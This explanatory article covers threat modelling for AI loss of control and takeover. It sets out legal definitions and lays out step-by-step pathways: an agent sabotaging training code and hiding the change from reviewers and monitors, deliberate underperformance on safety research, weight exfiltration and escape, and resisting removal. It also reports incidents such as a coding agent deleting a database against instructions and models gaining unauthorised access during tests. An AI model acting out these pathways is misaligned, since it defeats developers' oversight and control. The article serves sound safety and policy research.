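# Threat Modelling for AI Takeover and Loss of Control, and How to Test Policies Against It

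## What a threat model is and what counts as loss of control

AI loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The idea appears in a California statute, in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers and in the safety policies of several AI companies. Analysts build threat models to work out how loss of control could arise and whether a law or a technical measure would prevent it. A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular system in a particular setting could lead to a particular harm. Neither term has one agreed meaning in AI policy, and definitions of loss of control differ enough to change which events a law covers.

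### Threat models in computer security and in AI

The term "threat model" comes from computer security. When people began sharing computers in the early 1960s, some looked for weaknesses to exploit, so operators needed an orderly way to work out where an attack might come from and which defences to build first. In the late 1990s, Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote a checklist for this purpose called STRIDE. Its letters stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted).

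The *threat modeling* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on and the defence of a piece of data, an application, a host or a larger system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by security practitioners, reduces it to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

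Those questions also apply to AI, with one large change in who the attacker can be. In ordinary security the attacker is a person, either outside the organisation or inside it with some access. In a loss-of-control threat model the AI system itself may be on the attacking side, using access that its developer gave it. The EU's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), already covers this. Its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by people, such as a model copying its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) out of secure storage. The code calls threat modelling "systemic risk modelling", because the usual term has a specific meaning in cybersecurity, and defines it as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise.

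The Code has several lists of risks, including fourteen model capabilities and ten propensities that could be sources of risk, but a list of risks is not a threat model. An entry such as the capability to evade human oversight becomes part of a threat model only when someone specifies which system has it, which tools that system can access, which monitor it would have to get past, and what would happen if it did.

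A threat model also does not have to predict anything. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's planning for a space mission. NASA looks for failures plausible enough to deserve study or prevention, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. Bales adds that a threat model may be conditional, meaning that it describes what could go wrong if certain assumptions about the future hold. In Bales's own model, harms such as disinformation and growing inequality make each other worse until they amount to a catastrophe. The model assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. A reader who doubts one of these assumptions can still check whether the rest of the model follows from them, whereas a forecaster would also have to estimate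 how likely they are.

A threat model differs from a story in that each step has to be specific enough for a critic to produce evidence that it cannot happen, or to name a safeguard that would block it. A novelist can skip an awkward step, such as how the machine got the password. Stories are still useful, and many threat models begin as one.

### Misuse, malfunction, misalignment and structural risk

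Analysts usually sort AI risks by cause. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a criminal has a language model write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. A malfunction is harm from a system behaving in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. Bales gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because of a flaw in the system.

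Misalignment, a mismatch between the aims a system pursues and those its developer intended, is one cause of malfunction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates this. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and in training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent was still competent at the game, but it had learned a different goal from the one its trainers intended.

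Structural risk, which many writers call systemic risk, comes from many people's combined choices, with no single culprit or event. If firms everywhere automate office work, demand for human labour may fall and wages with it, even though no firm set out to lower wages and every system worked as its makers intended.

Loss of control is an outcome that any of these causes can produce. Bengio and colleagues place it under malfunctions, but add that a person could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems should be free of it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the possible causes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, argue that "pure malfunctions", meaning failures with no misaligned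 aim behind them, could cause a loss of control even if developers had solved alignment. Researchers also disagree about where misuse ends and misalignment begins. A threat model has to name the cause, because a safeguard against a malicious user may not work against a misaligned agent.

### Four definitions of loss of control

The definitions of loss of control that Stix and colleagues found among regulators in older industries offer little help with AI, because none involves a system that might act to keep people from regaining control. In aviation, the phrase can mean an aircraft's departure from its flight path. In the car industry, it can mean a turning motion that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended course, and in the nuclear sector, either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

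Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for severe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible". The definition in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is much wider and covers any risk that arises when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released the code in July 2025 as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

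California's law on frontier models, Senate Bill 53, uses the phrase "loss of control" but never defines it. The text, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), includes the idea in its definitions of two other terms. A "catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only where a single incident would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A "critical safety incident" includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

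The widest definition of loss of control is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven criteria, and a system needs to meet only one. For example, a system meets the definition if it behaves contrary to instructions, operates beyond the scope its designers intended, or pursues goals different from theirs. Only the last criterion, a catch-all for unpredictable behaviour "harmful to humanity", mentions harm.

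#### Whether people can regain control

The four texts differ most on recovery. The January 2025 edition of the international report used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left open whether an incident would count if recovery was difficult and expensive but successful. The 2026 wording settles the point by including cases where regaining control is "extremely costly". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the new definition and bases its whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". This is sensible for emergency planners, who can only plan a recovery where one is possible.

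The other three texts set no such condition. Under the Code of Practice, a risk can qualify as systemic without being difficult to reverse, which is only one of several "contributing" characteristics. The size of the harm matters under the California law. Neither harm nor recovery matters under the U.S. Senate bill, except in its catch-all provision.

#### How capable the system must be

Some writers tie loss of control to superintelligence or to machines more intelligent than people. Stix and colleagues found that others require only a "sufficiently capable" machine, in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase. Bengio and colleagues do not name a level, but in February 2026 they wrote that their scenarios would require systems to have substantially greater capabilities than they then had and to use them in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. In their account, besides being capable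 enough, a system must have a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

Legislators have mostly used training compute as a measurable substitute for capability. SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and the testing programme in the U.S. Senate bill has the same threshold. However, the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario refers only to "an artificial intelligence system", so a scenario involving a modest system could meet it.

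#### Whether oversight or control is lost

Oversight means that people can see and review what a system does, while control means that they can change it. Either can exist without the other, since an operator may watch a system that nobody can stop, or have a working off switch for a system that nobody is watching. Some definitions, including the one in the Code of Practice, concern control, while others, including one from the policy institute RAND that Stix and colleagues quote, concern failures of human oversight. SB 53 treats the two as separate kinds of catastrophic risk, one in which a model evades control and another in which it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The distinction matters for threat modelling because a failure of oversight calls for better monitoring, while a failure of control calls for the power to intervene.

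A more basic objection is that none of these texts explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires an ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and an organisation whose parts work towards roughly the same ends. The test is then whether people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, rather than whether they can constrain an AI system. The definition covers cases that the other texts miss, but its breadth makes it less suitable for law, since Chin, Chiodo and colleagues accept that the potential for loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. It is more useful for diagnosing which part of human control has failed.

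### Degrees of loss of control

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent harm of maximal severity, such as human extinction.

They arrived at these by reading 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They picked out passages that described in detail how an AI system could cause an outcome, either as a narrative or as a close logical argument, then kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. They could estimate the monetary cost of the outcome for only 12 scenarios, which they plotted on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity measured how many people an event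 affects and how badly, and persistence measured how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

Cost stood in for both. The scale on each axis is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log<sub>10</sub>(cost in dollars) ÷ log<sub>10</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>14</sup>)

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion, the top of the range, scores 100. Cost rises roughly thirtyfold with every ten points. The team based the line between deviation and bounded loss of control on a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold is about $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. The upper line marks existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

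None of the 12 scenarios was classed as deviation, and the least costly one cost about $30 billion. Eight were bounded: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. In one bounded scenario, from RAND, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports. Staff eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other four scenarios were strict, and all ended in human extinction.

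Stix and colleagues found it too hard to estimate a separate cost for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate on both axes of the graph for every scenario. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show a disaster that is severe but brief, or a change that is minor but permanent. They consider the two measures nearly equivalent for these 12 scenarios, and they invite others to find a better metric, perhaps one based on health or wellbeing.

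Permanence and severity do not always go together. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a loss people can never reverse need not end in extinction and might leave humanity alive but marginal. If the economy kept growing under AI management while people lost all say in it, the economic cost could be small or even negative, so the loss would hardly register on the scale.

The selection of outcomes also matters. Extinction is easy to put a price on, but the team left out disempowerment, which is hard to price, as too uncertain. The team also infers from the absence of small events that "loss of control" does not properly include minor mishaps. That absence is poor evidence about the limits of the term, because people writing about the consequences of future AI progress have little reason to describe a minor mishap.

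The three degrees are still useful as vocabulary, though not as a measurement. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, advises policymakers to say which degree they mean, because a minor failure and a catastrophe call for different legal obligations and responses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers another graded scale, which pays more attention to the controls themselves. At level 5, the control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised, corrective measures no longer work, and few options for containment remain.

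### Active loss, passive loss and takeover

Most of these scenarios involve *active* loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to control it, for example by disabling its monitor or copying itself to servers its developer cannot reach. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over one decision after another because the AI system is faster or cheaper. Eventually they can no longer take the decisions back, even though no system is resisting them, perhaps because nobody still knows how to do the work.

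Bengio and colleagues restrict their section on loss of control to the active kind and cover part of the passive kind under risks to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both in one definition. The choice affects what an analyst looks for. Tests for deception or self-copying can reveal something about the active kind, but obedient systems would pass them even if a government had come to depend on those systems completely.

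AI takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against human wishes. Bales summarises the best-known version, the power-seeking threat model, in which highly capable systems seek and acquire power, then use it to cause human extinction or disempower humanity. Many active losses of control would stop far short of takeover. For example, a rogue copy running on rented servers is outside human control but may have no power over anything else.

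Passive loss also differs from takeover in that people may lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues make the general point that disruption is enough for loss of control. If automated trading systems brought a market to a halt and nobody could restart it, people would have lost control of the market without any machine gaining it. The boundary is less clear if AI systems come to settle every important question about humanity's future because people gradually let them. Some writers would call that disempowerment a takeover, but under the definition here it would be one only if it went against human wishes.

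### How the definition decides a rule's scope

In 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit deleted a company's production database although its instructions forbade any changes. OpenAI's agent Operator was asked only to find the cheapest option, but bought it without asking the user. Stix and colleagues say that a literal reading of the EU Code could count both events as loss of control, since nobody was able to "reliably direct" the systems. They reject that reading because a systemic risk under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU market, and deleting a database does not have that impact.

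The table applies the four texts to the deleted database and to three hypothetical events.

| Event | Bengio and colleagues | Code of Practice | SB 53 | U.S. Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions; staff stop it at once | No: control is easy to regain | Yes on a literal reading; probably not as a systemic risk | No: nobody is hurt and the damage is too small | Yes: it acted contrary to instructions |
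| In real use, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring; the developer finds out and stops it | No: control is easy to regain | Arguable: deception is a listed source of the risk | Not as "loss of control", but a critical safety incident if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes: it subverted oversight |
| A model locks administrators out of hospital systems; patients die and recovery takes months | Yes, if the cost of recovery is extreme | Yes | Yes: it caused deaths | Yes |
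| An agency hands its decisions to obedient AI systems and can no longer take them back | Outside the section's active focus | Unclear: the listed sources mostly concern model behaviour | Hard to fit without a death, an injury or a single large incident | No, if every system follows its instructions |

The texts come close to agreeing only on the hospital case. The case of the deceptive model shows how much can depend on wording. The event may be reportable in California, but under a clause on deception that does not contain the words "loss of control". The case of the obedient agency may be the most lasting loss of the four, and it fits none of the texts well.

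A broad definition of loss of control suits a programme that gathers evidence, because small deviations may be early signs of larger failures. It suits an emergency power badly, because officials could invoke that power over an AI system's unwanted purchase. A narrow definition keeps attention on catastrophes, but it may exclude an event until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The invented sabotage example falls into that gap. A developer uses an AI agent to write the code that trains its next model. The agent alters the code so that the next model has an aim the developer never chose, and hides the change from the people and programs that review its work. The U.S. Senate bill already counts this tampering as a loss-of-control scenario, while Bengio and colleagues would count it only if the resulting system escaped human control and the developer could not regain control, or could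 do so only at extreme cost.

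## Describing how a loss of control would happen, step by step

To turn the sabotage example into a threat model, an analyst has to specify the agent, the code, the reviewers and what happens afterwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argued that few writers had done this for any route from present AI systems to a catastrophe. Since then, Apollo Research and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have published detailed pathways (chains of steps from normal use to a loss of control), at least for sabotage inside an AI developer.

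### The procedure, applied to the sabotage example

The analyst first specifies the system, its setting and the harm. In this example, the system is a coding agent inside one AI developer. It is allowed to propose changes to training code, which human reviewers and an automated monitor check. The harm is that the developer comes to rely on a successor agent with an aim nobody chose, and cannot correct that agent without extreme sacrifice.

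An analyst can also stop the chain earlier. Each pathway in Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage ends before any mass deaths, at an intermediate outcome, such as corrupted safety research, that could set up a later catastrophe. Anthropic expected the overwhelming majority of the risk it was studying to pass through some such outcome. Stopping there saves the analyst from guessing about the distant future, but it leaves out the argument for how that outcome would lead to catastrophe.

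The analyst next states what the scenario assumes about the agent's capabilities and aims. Here, the agent understands the training code well enough to change what the successor learns, and it has a lasting aim that the change would serve. The analyst should assume no more than the steps require. An agent that never made a mistake would get past every safeguard by definition, so the exercise could not show which safeguards help.

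The analyst then works backwards from the harm, asking at each step what must already have happened. The table has the harm in its top row, so the events happen in order from bottom to top.

| What must happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The successor acts on the hidden aim and staff cannot correct it | A rehearsed way to withdraw it and return to an earlier model |
| The developer puts the successor to wide use | Narrow permissions until outsiders have tested it |
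| Tests miss the aim | Tests that the agent neither wrote nor ran |
| Training instils the aim, and later training leaves it in place | Comparison with a model trained on independently checked code |
| The altered code runs | Review by people who understand it |
| The agent can change the code and recognises what it is for | Permissions that keep it away from its successor's training |
| The agent has an aim that the change serves | Alignment training, and tests of whether it worked |

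The steps in some rows could happen in other ways. Instead of editing the successor's code, the agent could corrupt its training data or distort the tests so that they miss an aim that arose by accident. A rule about permission to edit code would not prevent either, so each alternative needs its own list of safeguards.

Finally, the analyst lists what the threat model leaves out. This example omits an employee who plants the aim, a foreign government that steals the AI model, and an accidental coding error with the same effect. Without that list, a reader could mistake a low risk from this pathway for a low risk overall.

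### Sabotage of AI research inside a developer

In *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued that the decisive failure may come during alignment research, before superintelligence exists. AI systems of around human-level ability will probably take over most of this research, which aims to give AI systems the aims that people intend. If they corrupt it, people may go on to build and trust a misaligned superintelligence. Hubinger still expected most of the direct takeover risk to come from systems more intelligent than people.

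Hubinger describes a fictional company, MAGMA, whose model runs experiments, including tests for its own misalignment. Training has given the model an unintended goal, which it acts to preserve in its successors. It mislabels evidence of its deception and adds bugs that make safety experiments look more successful than they were. Staff find some bugs but take them for ordinary mistakes.

To do this, the model would have to make a plan, follow it consistently across many separate copies, understand its own situation, and avoid arousing suspicion. Hubinger's second scenario, in which AI assistants inside the US government pass secrets to China, requires the same four capabilities, so one evaluation could help assess both scenarios. Hubinger sketches such an evaluation as a war game in which copies of a model receive the same written strategy, cannot confer, and try to get a misaligned model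 past a simulated company's safety checks. Human teams also play, to make sure that winning is difficult but possible.

Hubinger also describes three arguments a developer could make before using such a model, each concerning a different part of the chain. In an alignment case, the developer shows that the model does not consistently pursue a misaligned goal. In a control case, the developer shows that the model could not substantially manipulate any critical organisation even if it tried. In a monitoring case, the developer shows only that they would detect such manipulation and have proof of it. Hubinger accepts this weaker assurance because people could probably recover from a single act of sabotage once they had evidence of it.

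One reader of the post objected that sabotage was more likely to fail and alert everyone than to succeed the first time. Anthropic later argued similarly that a handful of unambiguous detections could lead it to withdraw a model or change it heavily. The objection holds only if people recognise a fault as deliberate, which the staff at MAGMA do not. Another commenter proposed a more useful standard, under which the developer must get strong evidence of intent before the model has done a problematic amount of sabotage. Hubinger's interim restrictions would bar staff from using such a model in their daily work until the developer had made a safety case. The same commenter thought these restrictions "wildly unaffordable".

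Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) combines published scenarios of this kind into a map of branching pathways. The map applies to a highly capable system that its developer uses for AI research and that is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals covertly.

Good public evidence supports the first condition. AI companies describe extensive use of AI in their own research, and company leaders have talked of automating individual researchers by 2028. On capability, Apollo Research assumes that the system can take certain detailed actions, but not that it takes all of them perfectly or escapes detection. The third condition has the weakest support. A developer might plausibly deploy a scheming system without knowing, because the system hides its intentions, but this doesn't establish how likely such a system is to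 exist. The map is therefore conditional in the sense that Bales describes, and a policymaker can use it to see what a rule would block if such a system existed. It covers only pathways that the AI system carries out by itself, without a human accomplice.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes similar mechanisms. It came out of a two-day workshop where 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking broadly agreed on how autonomous AI research could create risks. Their agreement suggests that the pathway makes sense to people with different interests, but it is not evidence that it will happen.

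### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Apollo's map describes a type of system. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) takes on the harder task of analysing a particular model, Claude Opus 4, with the access and safeguards in place in summer 2025. Bowman and colleagues say they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it met a set standard.

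Bowman (2025) said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the project took about six months. The team had expected to make three independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would stop it if it tried. None was strong enough by itself. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". An unusual context might make a well-behaved model act out of character, and no leading developer had all the monitoring infrastructure that the last argument needed. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and combined them separately for each of nine pathways.

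The team spent most of its time finding out who would notice if the model misbehaved, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. In doing so, it talked to hundreds of people and found practical details, such as a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three pathways. The team kept revising its list of pathways until it was reasonably confident that ruling out all nine would rule out sabotage more broadly.

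For each pathway, Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It then graded how much reassurance each mitigating factor gave. The table shows those judgements, with the monitoring grades from both the pilot and the report that followed in February 2026.

| Pathway | Frequency; complexity | Reassurance from lack of motive | Reassurance from monitoring, 2025 | Same, February 2026 |
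|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread deliberate underperformance in safety research | High; low | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low; high | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low; high | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate; moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
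| Leaks that damage the developer | Low; low | Moderate | Weak | Not included |
| Escape and independent operation | Low; high | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Unauthorised copy running inside the developer | Moderate; high | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High; moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak |

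Which evidence matters for a pathway depends on how complex it is and how many separate acts it takes. An unreliable model would probably bungle a complex pathway in a way that someone would notice. A pathway that takes many acts would require consistent dangerous goals, which alignment tests have a reasonable chance of revealing. Leaks require neither skill nor persistence, and Anthropic found that pathway the hardest to rule out, although it was also the furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

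The pilot also lists events that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is that a model is used in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see its behaviour. Another is that a model performs a critical safety function and no expert routinely checks its work. Any threat model of a real system should include such a list, because the system and its permissions will change.

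Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) extended the analysis from one model to the whole company and added innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations to the threat model. Some of its reassurances were weaker than the pilot's. In 2025 Anthropic thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular safety experiment or safeguard. By February it had raised that figure to four times and cut its grade for limited dependence on AI from moderate to weak.

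METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the sabotage analysis of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is not available for a decision made before anyone uses the model.

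The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) changed the threat model to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and based its argument on eight numbered claims. It now separated known misalignment from misalignment that might exist without Anthropic's knowledge, and reversible threats from irreversible ones. One claim is that the threat modelling itself is sufficient, so a critic who thinks a pathway is missing can dispute that claim directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two models released in September rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

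The August analysis received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

### Escape and independent operation

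In this pathway, a system copies its own weights or another model's to computers outside the developer's control and runs the copy there. To escape this way, the system has to reach the weights, move them out without being stopped, find computers that can run them, and set up the software that lets the copy act. It then has to pay for computing power or steal access to it, and keep going without making the computing provider or any source of funds suspicious.

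Anthropic's 2025 analysis distinguished the start of this pathway from its continuation. Starting would take a few highly suspicious actions, and the developer can most easily intervene at this stage, with measures such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Continuing would take sustained work on difficult tasks, which Anthropic thought was near or beyond the limits of Opus 4. By then the people best placed to notice would be outside the developer, for example at a cloud company, so a law that applied only to AI developers would cover only the start.

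A model's motive for starting an escape can differ from its motive for continuing one. In Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4 tried to copy itself out only in unusual contexts, after many exchanges had led it to believe that this was the ethical choice. When testers placed it in a simulated escape, on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to carry on with the goals in those instructions and unlikely to report what had happened. Testing only whether the model would start an escape would have missed this behaviour.

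An unauthorised copy could run on the developer's own computers, where it would not need outside funding but would use scarce chips, and many employees might notice that those chips were unavailable. An escaped copy that failed to support itself could still do harm, because criminals might steal the weights from a less secure server. Anthropic added that possibility in February 2026, but still thought a successful escape by its current model was less likely to lead to catastrophe than most of the other pathways.

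Some early steps have now occurred by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The Record reported that OpenAI models had also broken out of an isolated test environment and breached production infrastructure. These incidents make it much harder to dismiss unauthorised access to outside systems as hypothetical. The Claude cases are weaker evidence of a wish to escape, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. Gaining access is also still far from operating independently.

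### Gradual handover and the polycrisis model

A passive loss of control happens as people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems. Bales calls the result "systemic control loss" and argues that it happens because groups that delegate to AI systems outcompete groups that do not, until the most powerful groups have handed over most of their decisions.

The results could be bad even if the systems are highly capable. Many would serve the narrow interests of one company or country and use up resources in conflict with others. Many would also pursue targets that are easy to measure, such as GDP, instead of what people care about, such as wellbeing. By then it would be hard to go back. Those who profit would have little reason to act, any group that withdrew alone would fall behind, and people might have lost the skills to tell what was wrong.

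An analyst can apply the same procedure to this pathway but has to choose a smaller setting than "society". Suppose the harm is that a benefits agency can no longer take decision-making back from an AI system. Working backwards, the analyst might find that nobody at the agency can still assess a claim, because it stopped training assessors. It stopped because the system was handling nearly every case, and it had expanded the system's role because each expansion saved money. The agency could interrupt this sequence by keeping trained staff and regularly processing some claims without the system. Competing companies would find such a safeguard harder to sustain, because the cost would fall on whichever company adopted it, so a rule might have to bind all of them.

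Bales's polycrisis model places this handover among other harms. The model consists of three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will interact so that their combined effect is much worse than the sum of each alone, and the combined effect will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales supports by describing how some harms weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as Covid at its peaks left Britain's health services with little spare capacity. Wealthy people could insulate themselves from the damage and so have less reason to prevent it. Disinformation could make it harder for everyone to agree on what is happening.

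In the model, gradual handover also makes takeover easier. If AI systems already make most important decisions, a system would need less capability to seize control, and an attempt would carry less risk. A weakened society would also be slower to recognise the attempt and organise against it. Someone who doubts that an AI system could take over a well-functioning society might still accept that one could take over a weakened one.

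Bales deliberately follows only the interactions that make things worse. Others could help, for example if a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents later harms, or if AI helps defend computer systems more than it helps attack them. Leaving these out is reasonable when showing that a catastrophe is plausible. But anyone who uses the model to compare policies has to include them, since a policy might work by strengthening a helpful interaction.

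### Choosing how many pathways to follow, and in which direction

Studying a few pathways in detail produces facts that an outline cannot, such as the file-permissions problem at Anthropic, but the real danger may lie on a pathway nobody wrote down. Anthropic addressed this by choosing pathways that were "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would give reasonably high assurance overall. This works only if a missing pathway would run into the same safeguards as the listed ones. A government team with less time and no access to a developer's staff could outline many pathways, then study in detail those that face the weakest safeguards. Safety engineers have methods for finding missing pathways.

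An analyst can work forwards from a capability or backwards from a harm. Working forwards means asking what a system could do with a capability such as writing software. This can uncover harms that nobody had considered, but the possibilities multiply quickly and most don't lead to harm. Working backwards includes only the steps that the harm requires. This is useful for testing policies, because a rule that reliably blocks a required step blocks the pathway, but the analyst has to think of the harm first. It is therefore sensible to work forwards to collect candidate harms, then backwards to build the pathway to each.

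### Common errors

The most common weakness in a pathway is a vague middle step. The beginning and end are usually concrete (an agent edits some code, people lose control), but the middle is a phrase such as "the system gains influence". Analysts can check a step by asking who would have to do what, or fail to do what, for it to happen. Anthropic's pathway for leaks has this kind of gap. The company reasoned that leaks could raise the risk of catastrophe by weakening Anthropic, on the stated assumption that its work reduces that risk on balance. A reader who thinks Anthropic adds to the risk would reach the opposite conclusion.

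A threat model can also omit a middle stage. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's argument in a separate threat model, about AI that automates research, left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. A policy that took effect only at full automation would come too late for that case.

Another error is to assume a motive without saying so. An analyst can easily move from "the system could hide its changes" to "the system would hide its changes", but the two statements rest on different evidence. Apollo avoids this error by making the inclination to scheme an explicit condition, and Anthropic avoids it by grading lack of motive separately from monitoring. Writing the motive down also prompts the analyst to ask whether the pathway needs one. After Anthropic added innocent mistakes as a cause, it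 could no longer dismiss the threat just by showing that a model had no dangerous goals.

A vivid scenario can seem more likely than it is, because details make it easier to imagine even though each one that has to be true makes it less probable. Removing the details one at a time shows which ones the harm depends on. In Hubinger's government scenario, the recipient of the secrets could be a country other than China without changing the pathway. But the pathway would fail if employees examined what they were approving before the assistant sent it, so policymakers should investigate whether employees would do that.

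## Using safety engineering to find missing failure paths

Reducing a scenario to its important details makes it easier to judge, but does not reveal scenarios that nobody has written. People who list pathways from imagination tend to start with the AI model and ask what it might do. They have also read the same published scenarios, so they may share blind spots. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting as ways to identify hazards, but described no systematic method.

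Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and chemicals have worked for decades on finding missing failure paths. Three of their methods can help: fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Each gives the analyst a structure to fill in, so a gap shows up as a blank.

### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. An AND gate means that all the events directly below it must happen to cause the event above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of the method.

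For the sabotage example, the top event could be that the developer puts a successor with a hidden aim into wide use. A small tree for it would read:

- top event = tests miss the aim AND (code route OR data route)
- code route = agent alters the code AND reviewer misses it AND monitor misses it
- data route = agent alters the training data AND nobody checks the data

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. This tree has two: the three failures on the code route plus the failed tests, and the two failures on the data route plus the failed tests. Requiring a second code reviewer would add a failure to the first set but leave the second, shorter set unchanged. Better tests would help against both.

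The AND gates can make a route look safer than it is. The tree shows the reviewer and the monitor as separate obstacles, but they may fail for the same reason. For instance, if both rely on the agent's own explanation of its code, one misleading explanation could cause two of the three failures on the code route.

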